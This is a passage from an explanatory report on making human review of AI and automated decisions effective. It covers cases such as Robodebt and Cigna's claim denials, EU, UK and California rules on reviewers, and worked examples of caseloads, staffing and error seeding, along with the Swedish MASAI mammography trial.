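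Some staff saw that the debts were wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the royal commission into the scheme that she had raised her concerns within the department and written to its head in early 2017. The scheme continued for more than two years afterwards. Taylor had the knowledge to recognise the errors, but neither she nor her colleagues had the authority to stop them, which Sterz and colleagues would call a lack of causal power.

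These failures are established facts. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt calculated from averaged income. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge said the government had wrongly claimed about 1.76 billion dollars in debts from about 433,000 people. The royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

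### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per claim

The evidence about the US health insurer Cigna comes from journalism, and the company disputes it. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which checks whether the test or procedure on a claim is on the insurer's list of those accepted for the diagnosis. If it isn't, the system passes the claim to a company doctor to sign the denial. According to internal documents the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

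At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. Spending even two minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours, or roughly 30 doctors working full-time for the two months. A former Cigna doctor described signing denials in batches without opening the patients' files, so the average doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for a second.

If the report is accurate, the reviewers lacked time. They were qualified doctors, so training wasn't the obvious problem, and they could have opened the files that held the information they needed. A clearer explanation of each denial would not have helped a reviewer who signed fifty at once.

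Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says PxDx is a simple code-matching tool that involves no AI, covers relatively inexpensive tests and procedures, and is used only after patients have been treated. If the matching rules are nearly always right, having a doctor examine each file might prevent few mistakes, but then the doctor's signature also adds little, and patients who assume a doctor has considered their claim are mistaken. Patients sued Cigna over the same practice in California in 2023. Their complaint contains allegations, not court findings.

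### Reasons for rejecting, none for accepting

The British Home Office, which handles immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which people's cases officials should pursue and what they should do next. In 2024 the campaign group Privacy International published documents about the tool it had obtained through freedom of information requests. According to the group, officials have to write an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one.

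The Home Office says the tool follows fixed rules and doesn't learn from data, and that a person reviews every recommendation. Privacy International argues that the design encourages officials to rubber-stamp the recommendations. The documents support Privacy International's account of how the tool works, but they don't show how often officials accept recommendations they should have rejected.

Suppose an official must write a five-minute explanation for each recommendation they reject, and ten of the 100 they receive are wrong. An official who catches all ten spends 50 minutes on explanations. A colleague who accepts everything spends none, and has a cleaner record if supervisors read only the explanations. Officials keep the formal authority to say no, but using it takes up their own time. Examiners at the US Patent Office face a similar imbalance, and they granted more patents as their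 hours shrank.

An employer may have good reasons for such a rule. Written reasons discourage people from rejecting sound recommendations out of prejudice and can help developers find faults in the software. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that professionals might engage more with an AI if they had to say why they overruled it.

That suggestion makes sense for the breast radiologists, who could dismiss the AI's marks with a glance. Having to give a reason would have slowed them down and might have prompted a closer look. For the immigration officials, accepting is the quickest response, so requiring reasons only for rejection makes it more tempting to accept without checking. Requiring reasons is more likely to improve checking when the rule applies to whichever answer reviewers would otherwise give without looking. Applying it to both answers would avoid favouring either,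 but an official with 100 recommendations would have to write 100 explanations and would probably soon be pasting in the same sentence.

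## What law and official guidance require of employers

Lawmakers have paid far more attention to whether a person takes part in a decision than to how that person works. The most detailed law so far, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, will require employers to give some reviewers the competence, training, authority and support they need, but it sets no minimum time per case. Employers usually decide whether their officials must give reasons for accepting an AI's recommendation, rejecting it, or both.

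### What the supplier and the employer owe the reviewer

The AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use it. An employer that buys a tool is normally a deployer. The oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, as well as some medical devices. Nevada's drafting tool would very likely be high-risk if a European agency used it.

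Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable reviewers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

The employer's main duty is in Article 26 of the EU AI Act. As worded on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and keep its logs for at least six months. Competence and authority cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power, but the Act doesn't define "necessary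 support". A manager and a reviewer could therefore disagree about whether a help desk is enough or whether support must include time to open the file.

The Act divides responsibility for automation bias awkwardly. Under Article 14, the provider must enable reviewers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how much time the reviewer has. Awareness is also a weak safeguard, since a warning didn't make the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment more sceptical of a discriminatory AI.

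### Later dates and a weaker duty on AI literacy

Employers don't have to comply with Article 26 yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Lawmakers postponed them from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are fixed, however, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

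A high-risk system already in use on the start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore put a credit tool into service in November 2027 and never have any duties to the tool's reviewers under Article 26, as long as the design stayed much the same. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

The Omnibus didn't change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. It lets the Commission limit Article 14 for certain products if other EU product rules protect people equally well, but this power doesn't extend to Article 26. A hospital would therefore still have to train and support the staff who oversee an AI medical device, even if device rules replaced part of Article 14.

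The Omnibus weakened Article 4, on AI literacy. The article has applied to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones, since February 2025. Employers originally had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support its development, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers said a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies.

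An employer that offers a suitable course probably complies with the new Article 4 even if some staff learn little from it. Once Article 26 applies, people who oversee high-risk systems must actually have the necessary competence, so offering them a course won't be enough. Until then, Article 4 is the only one of the three articles that binds employers. It is unclear how much the change to Article 4 matters for checking, because researchers haven't yet shown that general AI courses help people catch wrong outputs.

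### No limit on cases per reviewer

None of the three articles sets a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload or a general staffing level. The nearest thing to a staffing rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera footage to a database. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide on a commercial website, says the Act prescribes a number of people only here, with exceptions for some policing, migration and border uses. The rule doesn't limit how many matches the same two people can confirm in a day.

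Article 26 also leaves employers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. An employer could cite this to defend a small team. But the freedom is about how to carry out the measures, and a regulator could reply that a team too small to do so lacks the necessary support.

Suppose an agency gives its reviewers four minutes per benefits claim, but reading an average file takes twelve. Even if the reviewers are well trained and have full authority to override the AI, they can't oversee it effectively. It seems reasonable to treat this as a breach of Article 26, though no court has tested that interpretation because the duties don't apply yet.

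The provider's instructions could also set a minimum review time, since they must describe the oversight measures and employers must follow them. If the instructions for a drafting tool required at least twenty minutes of review per ruling, an employer that allowed only ten would be in breach. But providers have little reason to include such a requirement, because quick reviews help them sell the tool.

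The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who work through companies such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. It requires these companies to have "sufficient human resources" to oversee how automated decisions affect those workers. The oversight staff must have the authority to override decisions, and the company may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. The directive doesn't set a staffing number either, but an overworked team could challenge its staffing more easily under this wording than under "necessary support". Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

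### When a reviewer's involvement counts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions for some contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent. Article 22 doesn't apply if a person genuinely takes part in the decision, so employers have a strong incentive to add a reviewer and may be tempted to add one who only signs.

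In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities warned that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

These guidelines set no minimum review time, but considering all the relevant data takes time. Suppose a European agency adopted the hypothetical target of thirty-six rulings a day per referee, and reading one appeal file took twelve minutes. Reading the files alone would take more than seven hours, but a referee has only six hours a day for rulings. The agency couldn't plausibly claim that its referees had considered all the data in every case.

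Courts have also looked at how decisions are made in practice. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. That year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's deactivations of drivers' accounts were solely automated decisions because staff involvement was little more than symbolic. The EDPS similarly recommends that organisations treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

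The European Commission says in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that human involvement has no effect on whether an AI system is high-risk, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) points out. On this view, employers can't avoid the AI Act's high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

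The Commission has also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a wider package of changes to data law. Disagreement about the package's content had delayed a vote as of July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Britain and California

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations can make most significant decisions this way if they inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records. A British employer has less reason than one in the EU to pretend that a person made the decision, but also less reason to pay for a review before it takes effect.

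The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, wrote its guidance on AI under the earlier law and has been revising it. According to the guidance, reviewers should weigh the AI's recommendation, consider all the available input data, have a sense of how often the system could be wrong, and feel confident that their employer won't penalise them for overriding it.

The regulator also warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. An employer with a high agreement rate therefore needs other evidence that its reviewers check the AI's outputs.

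California's privacy regulations define human involvement. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about jobs, credit, housing, education or healthcare have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must give people notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The technology doesn't count as replacing human decision-making if a reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

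Suppose a recruiter has 36 seconds per application. She may understand the AI's score and have the power to ignore it, but if she has no time to open the CV, she isn't analysing the other relevant information. The employer would then have to give applicants notice and possibly an opt-out, even though a person approved every result.

An earlier draft of the California regulations also covered technology that substantially helped a person decide. The regulator dropped that part, so the rules do not cover a tool if a person properly reviews its output. The table compares what a reviewer needs under each law and what the employer gains from having a reviewer.

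| Rules | What the reviewer needs | What changes for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Competence, training, authority and support | Nothing, because oversight is compulsory and the system stays high-risk |
| GDPR, Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Authority, competence and consideration of all relevant data | The restrictions on solely automated decisions don't apply |
| UK rules since February 2026 | Meaningful involvement in the decision | The safeguards for solely automated decisions don't apply |
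| California privacy regulations | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of all relevant information, and authority | The notice and opt-out duties don't apply |

California's regulations cover businesses but not government agencies. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) mentions Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the states building rules for public-sector AI, including human review. He argues that policymakers tend to ask whether a person can technically intervene, not whether that person is in a position to scrutinise the output. His article is an opinion piece and doesn't examine how review works in those states.

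### What the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends

The EDPS's September 2025 paper on human oversight goes into more detail about working conditions than any of these laws. The paper isn't binding, and the EDPS states that it doesn't interpret the law. The EDPS supervises EU institutions rather than private companies or national agencies. An employer can use the paper as advice on what makes oversight work, but following it doesn't guarantee compliance with the AI Act or the GDPR.

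The EDPS recommends giving reviewers sufficient time, and how much they need depends on the judgement they have to make. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows a traffic offence. The paper offers no formula for calculating this time, and it supports the recommendation with research on aviation, not office work.

Reviewers should also have stable contracts, fair wages and healthy working hours. The EDPS gives the counterexample of content moderators at subcontractors of large technology companies, who have seconds to judge violent or abusive material and often get no mental health support. Employers should make sure reviewers can override a system without fearing open or hidden consequences. When an error gets through, employers should look for causes such as too many alerts or poor procedures before blaming the reviewer.

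The EDPS's list of training contents includes

- how the system works, and its capabilities and limitations
- examples of its failures, and how to respond to the most common ones
- the procedures for approving or rejecting an output
- the tools for regaining control or correcting the system
- the purpose of the review, including whether false alarms or missed cases do more harm
- criteria for a good decision where there is no objectively right answer

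Employers should also adapt the training to people's expertise and experience. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues partly supports the recommendation to show failures. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for something similar to the guidance on purpose and criteria.

### The objection that oversight rules excuse bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that restrict solely automated decisions, emphasise human discretion or require meaningful human input. He argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and that person may take the blame when it fails.

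The EDPS gives an example of the problem Green has in mind. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in several cases, and its suppliers relied on doctors to catch the errors. According to the EDPS, many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the recommendations with confidence. Requiring hospitals to have a doctor approve each recommendation would not have improved the system.

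Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The agency could adopt the system only after the public had been given the chance to review and approve that justification. The EDPS describes a related proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux, under which organisations would justify deploying a system and disclose the results of testing their oversight.

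Defenders of the AI Act can reply that its duties are general because it covers uses as different as hiring and medical scans, and that standards and enforcement can make them specific. The Omnibus now requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, and the Commission could use them to explain that "necessary support" includes enough time. Once the duties apply, a company that breaches Article 26 could be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

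Regulators could at least require employers to write down how much time they allow workers to review AI outputs. Gaube and colleagues include this time when they describe the oversight arrangement in an example about AI that reads head scans. An inspector could compare the employer's figure with the logs and the length of the files.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with a requirement for effective human oversight. An inspector can quickly confirm that staff have attended a course and that the override button works. Finding out whether staff catch errors is harder, because the inspector would need results from a test with errors planted in the AI's outputs.

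The reply is convincing where reviewers could do the job with more time or training. It doesn't answer Green where they would still fail, and the medical students who missed most of the dangerous prescriptions even with no deadline suggest that such cases exist. Enforcement also tends to come after the harm, whereas Green would make the agency prove its case beforehand. His approach has drawbacks too. Testing and public approval could delay a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the staff it assists, and public approval makes more sense for a benefits agency than for a private employer. But the Commission could adopt his demand for evidence without requiring public approval, by advising employers in its guidelines on Article 26 to test their reviewers at the planned caseload before using a system.

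## Setting caseloads, staffing and training for a review step

Before testing reviewers at a planned caseload, an employer needs to estimate how many cases they can handle. Naito proposes the condition V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the number of minutes it takes to check one properly, and C is the reviewers' capacity in minutes. If V × L exceeds C, reviewers have to skip some outputs or check each one less thoroughly. The number of errors they miss is V × p × (1 − d), where p is the share of outputs that are wrong and d is the detection rate.

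Naito presents this as a hypothesis and collected no data to test it. Forty hours of checks won't fit into thirty hours of work, but it is much less certain how far detection falls when an office goes over the limit, and the drop probably differs between kinds of case.

### Forty hours of checks, thirty hours of reviewers

In an invented example, an AI system produces 400 outputs a day, of which 20 (5%) are wrong. A full check takes six minutes, so checking every output would take 40 hours. The employer has five reviewers who can each spend six hours a day on checks, or 30 hours in total. They fully check 300 outputs and glance at the other 100, which takes negligible time.

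A full check catches 70% of errors and a glance catches 10%. If the day's 20 errors are evenly spread, 15 are in the outputs that get a full check and 5 are in those that get a glance. Reviewers miss 30% of the 15, which is 4.5, and 90% of the 5, which is also 4.5, so 9 errors get through each day.

Two more reviewers would bring capacity to 42 hours, enough to check all 400 outputs. Reviewers would then miss 30% of the 20 errors, or 6. Hiring a third or fourth new reviewer wouldn't reduce that number unless they improved the checks.

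The employer could instead use a flag to choose which outputs get a full check. Suppose the flag marks half of the outputs as risky, and that half contains 16 of the 20 errors. The five reviewers fully check all 200 flagged outputs first and miss 4.8 errors. They then have time to fully check 100 of the other 200, where they miss 0.6 of 2 errors. They only glance at the last 100 and miss 1.8 of 2 errors. In total, they miss 7.2 errors.

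| Arrangement | Errors in the flagged half | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Five reviewers, no flag | | 9 |
| Seven reviewers, no flag | | 6 |
| Five reviewers, good flag | 16 of 20 | 7.2 |
| Five reviewers, useless flag | 10 of 20 | 9 |
| Five reviewers, misleading flag | 6 of 20 | 10.2 |

A flag could mislead reviewers if it relied on the AI's own confidence and the AI was most confident when it was wrong. Reviewers might also check unflagged outputs less carefully. If their full checks of those outputs caught only 40% of errors, 7.8 errors would get through with the good flag and 10.5 with the useless one, which is worse than having no flag.

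The 70% figure is invented but plausible. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Germany's screening programme detected 69.9% to 71.7% of breast cancers between 2011 and 2016, even with two readings of each mammogram.

### Paying for explanations and training out of the same hours

Suppose the employer adds a written explanation that takes two minutes to read, so a full check takes eight minutes. Five reviewers can now fully check only 225 outputs. If the explanation doesn't help them find errors, they miss 11.25 errors instead of 9. To bring that back down to 9, the explanation would have to raise the detection rate of a full check from 70% to 90%. With nine reviewers, the office could give all 400 outputs an eight-minute check, and any improvement in detection would reduce the number of missed errors. An explanation that takes time to read is therefore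 much more likely to help in a well-staffed office.

An explanation that saves time has the opposite effect. If page references cut a full check to four and a half minutes without lowering detection, five reviewers could check everything and only 6 errors would get through, the same result as hiring two more reviewers. In an office that already had seven reviewers, the references would not help them catch any more errors.

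Training also takes hours away from checking. A 20-hour course for five reviewers takes 100 hours, enough time for 1,000 full checks. Replacing those checks with glances lets through 30 more errors. If the course raised the detection rate of a full check from 70% to 80%, reviewers would catch 1.5 more errors a day and make up the loss in 20 working days. If it didn't raise detection, as may be true of general AI courses, they would never make up the loss.

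Seven reviewers may also be too few to check every output if they have to redo the rejected ones by hand. At 30 minutes each, redoing the 14 errors they catch would add seven hours of work a day. That brings the total to 47 hours a day, which requires eight reviewers.

Staff also won't all be at work every working day. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) assumes that a Norwegian radiologist is available for 180 days a year instead of the standard 226, because of sick leave, education and other absences. At that rate, an office needs about ten employees to have eight at work.

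### When hiring can't keep up

Naito shows that checking work that grows by a fixed percentage each year eventually exceeds capacity that grows by a fixed amount. At 30% growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays this by 2.6 years if there is no further hiring. Permanently removing 95% of the work delays it by 11.4 years. In the invented office, seven reviewers have 42 hours for 40 hours of checks, so at 30% growth they would run out of time again in about ten weeks. Fourteen reviewers would have enough time for almost three years.

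Slowing growth in the work helps more. Cutting that growth from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time left before overload. Hiring can keep up indefinitely only if the number of reviewers grows by at least the same percentage as the work.

This result applies to fields where anyone can submit work and AI makes submissions easy to produce, such as patents, court filings and academic papers. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the hospital controls the caseload and extra staff may be enough. Nevada's benefit appeals are probably in between. The drafting tool doesn't create more appeals, but claimants might file more if they use AI to write them.

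An employer can also cause the growth, as the software company did when it set a target to double each engineer's output. Naito proposes limiting how much each outside submitter can send in. An employer whose own AI produces the outputs has the easier option of producing fewer.

### Measuring how long a proper check takes

An employer has to measure L and d on its own cases. It could take a few hundred past cases with known answers and have reviewers check the AI outputs for them, including some wrong ones, without a target or countdown. It should do this before setting any targets, because people in the alien-prescribing experiment seemed to keep hurrying after the timer was removed.

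The employer should then assign different time allowances at random, such as three, six and twelve minutes, to find out when extra time stops helping reviewers catch more errors. The trial would also show whether it is better to check 300 outputs for six minutes each or all 400 for four and a half. In the invented office, the shorter check is better if it catches more than 55% of errors.

Existing computer logs are a poor substitute for a trial. In the Norwegian screening data, recorded reading times ranged from zero seconds to 4 hours and 47 minutes. Hovda and colleagues excluded readings of more than ten minutes, assuming that the radiologist had been interrupted or had forgotten to log out. The remaining readings had a median of 25 seconds and a mean of 41 seconds, so an employer who staffed for the median would provide only about 60% of the hours those readings took. Hovda and colleagues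 budgeted one minute per reading, partly because some of the work happens outside the recorded time.

### Seeding known errors

Reviewers probably check more carefully in a trial than during normal work. To measure detection in daily work, the employer can insert known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security uses a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional threats to X-ray images of baggage at unpredictable times. According to the EDPS, screeners get immediate feedback on what they found and missed, so the system provides practice as well as measurement. The EDPS gives no figures on how much their detection improves.

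If each of the five reviewers in the invented office got one seeded error a day, the employer would have 100 results after 20 working days, and the checking would take about ten hours. If the reviewers caught 70 of the 100 errors, their true detection rate would probably be between 60% and 80%. A single reviewer who caught 14 of 20 might have a true rate anywhere from below 50% to close to 90%. A month of results can therefore give a useful estimate for the office as a whole, but it is too little to rank individuals or decide anyone's pay.

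The seeded errors should resemble mistakes the AI actually makes, such as those found through appeals. If a benefits agency seeded only wrong citations, it wouldn't learn whether referees notice missing documents. The software also has to remove every seeded error before it affects anyone. The employer should tell staff that it seeds errors, even if it doesn't say when, or they may reasonably see the practice as a trap.

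Override rates are a weak substitute for seeding, because they can fall when checking gets worse. Naito points out that an organisation sees only the errors its reviewers catch, which number V × p × d. In the invented office, reviewers catch 11 errors a day. If they became overloaded and caught only 6 a day, a manager could easily conclude that the AI had improved.

A minimum screen time does not ensure that reviewers check each output properly. At six minutes each, 400 outputs require 40 hours, so five reviewers with less than eight hours each would have to fall behind or open several cases at once. A record of 1.2 seconds per claim can show that nobody did a proper check, but six minutes on the screen may include a phone call.

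### Redistributing work in Swedish breast screening

Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial tested whether AI can help direct reviewers' time to the right cases. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading.

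In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how radiologists read mammograms with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each level. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the images without the marks. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

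In the first 80,000 women, the AI-supported group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the standard group. The table shows results for the whole trial. The first row comes from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the others come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026).

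| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. The previous screening either missed them or took place before they were visible. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI-supported reading would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers, and they did. Sensitivity was higher with AI, by a statistically significant margin, and specificity was the same in both groups, so radiologists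 using AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms.

MASAI is good evidence that an organisation can cut reviewing work without harming results if it has a reliable way to rank cases. In earlier studies of the same AI software, the tenth of mammograms it rated riskiest contained 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening, though only 45% of interval cancers. That flag separates cases much better than the one in the invented office. But it was built to detect cancer, and a benefits agency would need a flag for drafts in which its AI had made a mistake, which may be harder to build.

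The trial also combined the risk scores with marks on the images, so it can't show how much each contributed. Sixteen radiologists at one hospital unit did all the reading, and 14 had more than five years' experience. Other places may save less. In Denmark, AI-assisted reading reduced the workload by 33.5%, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

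A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI. The savings came from dropping the second reading for about nine tenths of the women, so an office that already has only one reviewer per case can't save time in the same way.

The 44% drop in readings may also save less than 44% of reading time, because Lång and colleagues counted readings, not minutes, and the mammograms that lost their second reading may have been the quickest to read. Hovda and colleagues estimate that using AI to replace one of the two readers of each woman's mammograms in Norway would reduce screen-reading from 9% of breast radiologists' total work to 4.5%. If AI also raised the share of women recalled for further tests from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra appointments would take more time than the AI saved.

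Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, the AI group had 36,886 fewer readings and 44 more recalls than the control group. Under the Norwegian assumptions of one minute per reading and one hour per recall, the AI saved about 615 hours of reading and added 44 hours of follow-up, a net saving of about 571 hours.

### Spending hours where they catch the most errors

In the hypothetical office, one more hour of reviewer time lets reviewers do ten full checks instead of ten glances, which catches 0.3 more errors on average. An employer can compare other measures with this result.

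To protect reviewers' time, an employer has to give them fewer other tasks and not fill the freed hours with more cases. The patent records and some of the experiments on time pressure support doing this, but the electronic prescribing experiment suggests it may not be enough. It also takes up reviewer hours, so the employer should first test with seeded errors whether its own staff catch more when they have more time.

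A caseload cap keeps a growing queue from cutting into that time. Naito suggests plotting reviewers' workload against their error rate and setting the cap safely below the point where errors begin to rise. Most of the evidence for caps is evidence for giving reviewers more time. A cap also limits reviewers' work without dealing with the excess cases. If the invented office capped full checks at 300 a day and held back the rest, it would have 2,000 cases waiting after 20 working days. Some of these would be people waiting for money, so the office would also need a plan to hire or to produce fewer outputs.

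Reviewers who aren't told what to skip decide for themselves. In a study reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on the AI's known weaknesses, on borderline grades, or on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The first two are sensible ways to choose, but answers that are enjoyable to grade aren't necessarily the risky ones.

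Triage is supported by the strongest trial, at least for mammograms. It takes little extra work once the flag exists, but the employer has to keep checking a random sample of unflagged cases, or it won't notice when the flag stops working.

Random sampling by itself is better for measuring errors than for preventing them. The EDPS warns that people outside the sample get no protection and that reviewers often find a mistake only after it has done harm. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the AI is unsure. Sampling is still more honest than glancing at every output. If the invented office left 100 outputs unreviewed and recorded this, 9.5 errors would get through instead of 9, but nobody would believe that a person had checked all 400.

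A second reader catches more errors but takes more staff time. If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and miss them independently, together they catch 91%. But with 30 hours, the invented office could double-check only 150 outputs, and nearly 12 errors would get through. Both readers may also miss the same error because they have seen the same AI draft. A meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite suggests that double reading finds only 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Second readers therefore make most sense for a small group of high-risk cases, which is how MASAI used them.

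The EDPS distinguishes two ways to organise oversight by two people. The second person can review the first one's decision, or both can decide without seeing each other's answer, which avoids anchoring on the first answer. Either way, each may assume that the other will be careful. Gaube and colleagues worked through an example about hiring and found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

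Practice with failures is probably the best training to try first, although the evidence comes from one small experiment. It can take little extra work, because an employer that already seeds errors only has to show reviewers the ones they missed. A reviewer in the invented office who gets one seeded error a day and misses 30% would have about six misses to learn from in 20 working days.

Rotation could mean moving reviewers between types of case, or having them do some cases without AI. The argument for it rests mostly on the theories about attention and lost practice. Doing ten of the 400 cases by hand, at 30 minutes each instead of six, would take four more hours a day. Reviewers could catch 1.2 more errors by spending those hours on full checks instead. Besides giving reviewers practice, the ten cases would provide independent answers to compare with the AI's.

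Finally, someone needs the power to stop the queue of AI drafts. Rejecting one draft doesn't help much if an update has made the AI cite a repealed law in every fifth ruling. If the error rate in the invented office jumped to 20%, reviewers would face 80 errors a day and miss 36, even if they were as careful as before. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital arrangement in which a clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the supplier. Harm can continue for a long time when staff lack that power, as it did under Robodebt.

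Stopping the queue delays work, and reviewers are unlikely to do it if their own targets still apply while it is closed. The employer could therefore suspend the targets automatically during a stop and agree in advance what justifies one, such as three similar errors in a morning.

### When checking uses up the savings

AI can still save time when workers check its outputs properly, depending on how long the work takes without it. Some employers will object that checking uses up all the time they bought the AI to save. In the invented office, doing 400 cases by hand at 30 minutes each would take 200 staff hours a day, while checking every AI output and redoing the rejected ones takes 47. A full check could take almost 29 minutes per case before the savings disappeared.

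Nevada also has room for longer reviews. Suppose a referee spent an hour reviewing each draft and about three more hours rewriting the one in ten that was wrong. The average would be 78 minutes per draft, which still saves more than half the time. The agency would lose the savings only if a proper check required reading the entire file and that reading made up most of the three hours' work.

The objection is stronger when the task is quick. If a radiologist needs 25 seconds to read a mammogram, checking the AI's reading instead can't save much time, so any large saving has to come from having radiologists read fewer mammograms. An employer may also have budgeted too little time for each check, in which case the project could still save money, but less than the supplier promised.

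If proper checking is too expensive, the employer can use the AI for fewer cases, improve it, or audit a sample instead of checking each output. The table compares these options in the invented office. The hours include time spent correcting the errors that reviewers catch, and a full check always catches 70% of errors.

| Option | Staff hours a day | AI errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | None, but people make their own |
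| AI for everything, all outputs checked | 47 | 6 |
| AI only for the half without a flag, all outputs checked | 121 | 1.2 |
| Better AI (2.5% wrong), all outputs checked | 43.5 | 3 |
| Full automation, 30 random outputs audited | 3.5 | 19 |

Narrower use is expensive and may not reduce errors overall. With the good flag, 8% of AI drafts in the flagged half are wrong, and 2.4% still contain an error after a full check. Doing these cases by hand reduces mistakes only if people get fewer than 2.4% of them wrong. Narrower use makes more sense when the AI does very badly or reviewers can't spot its mistakes.

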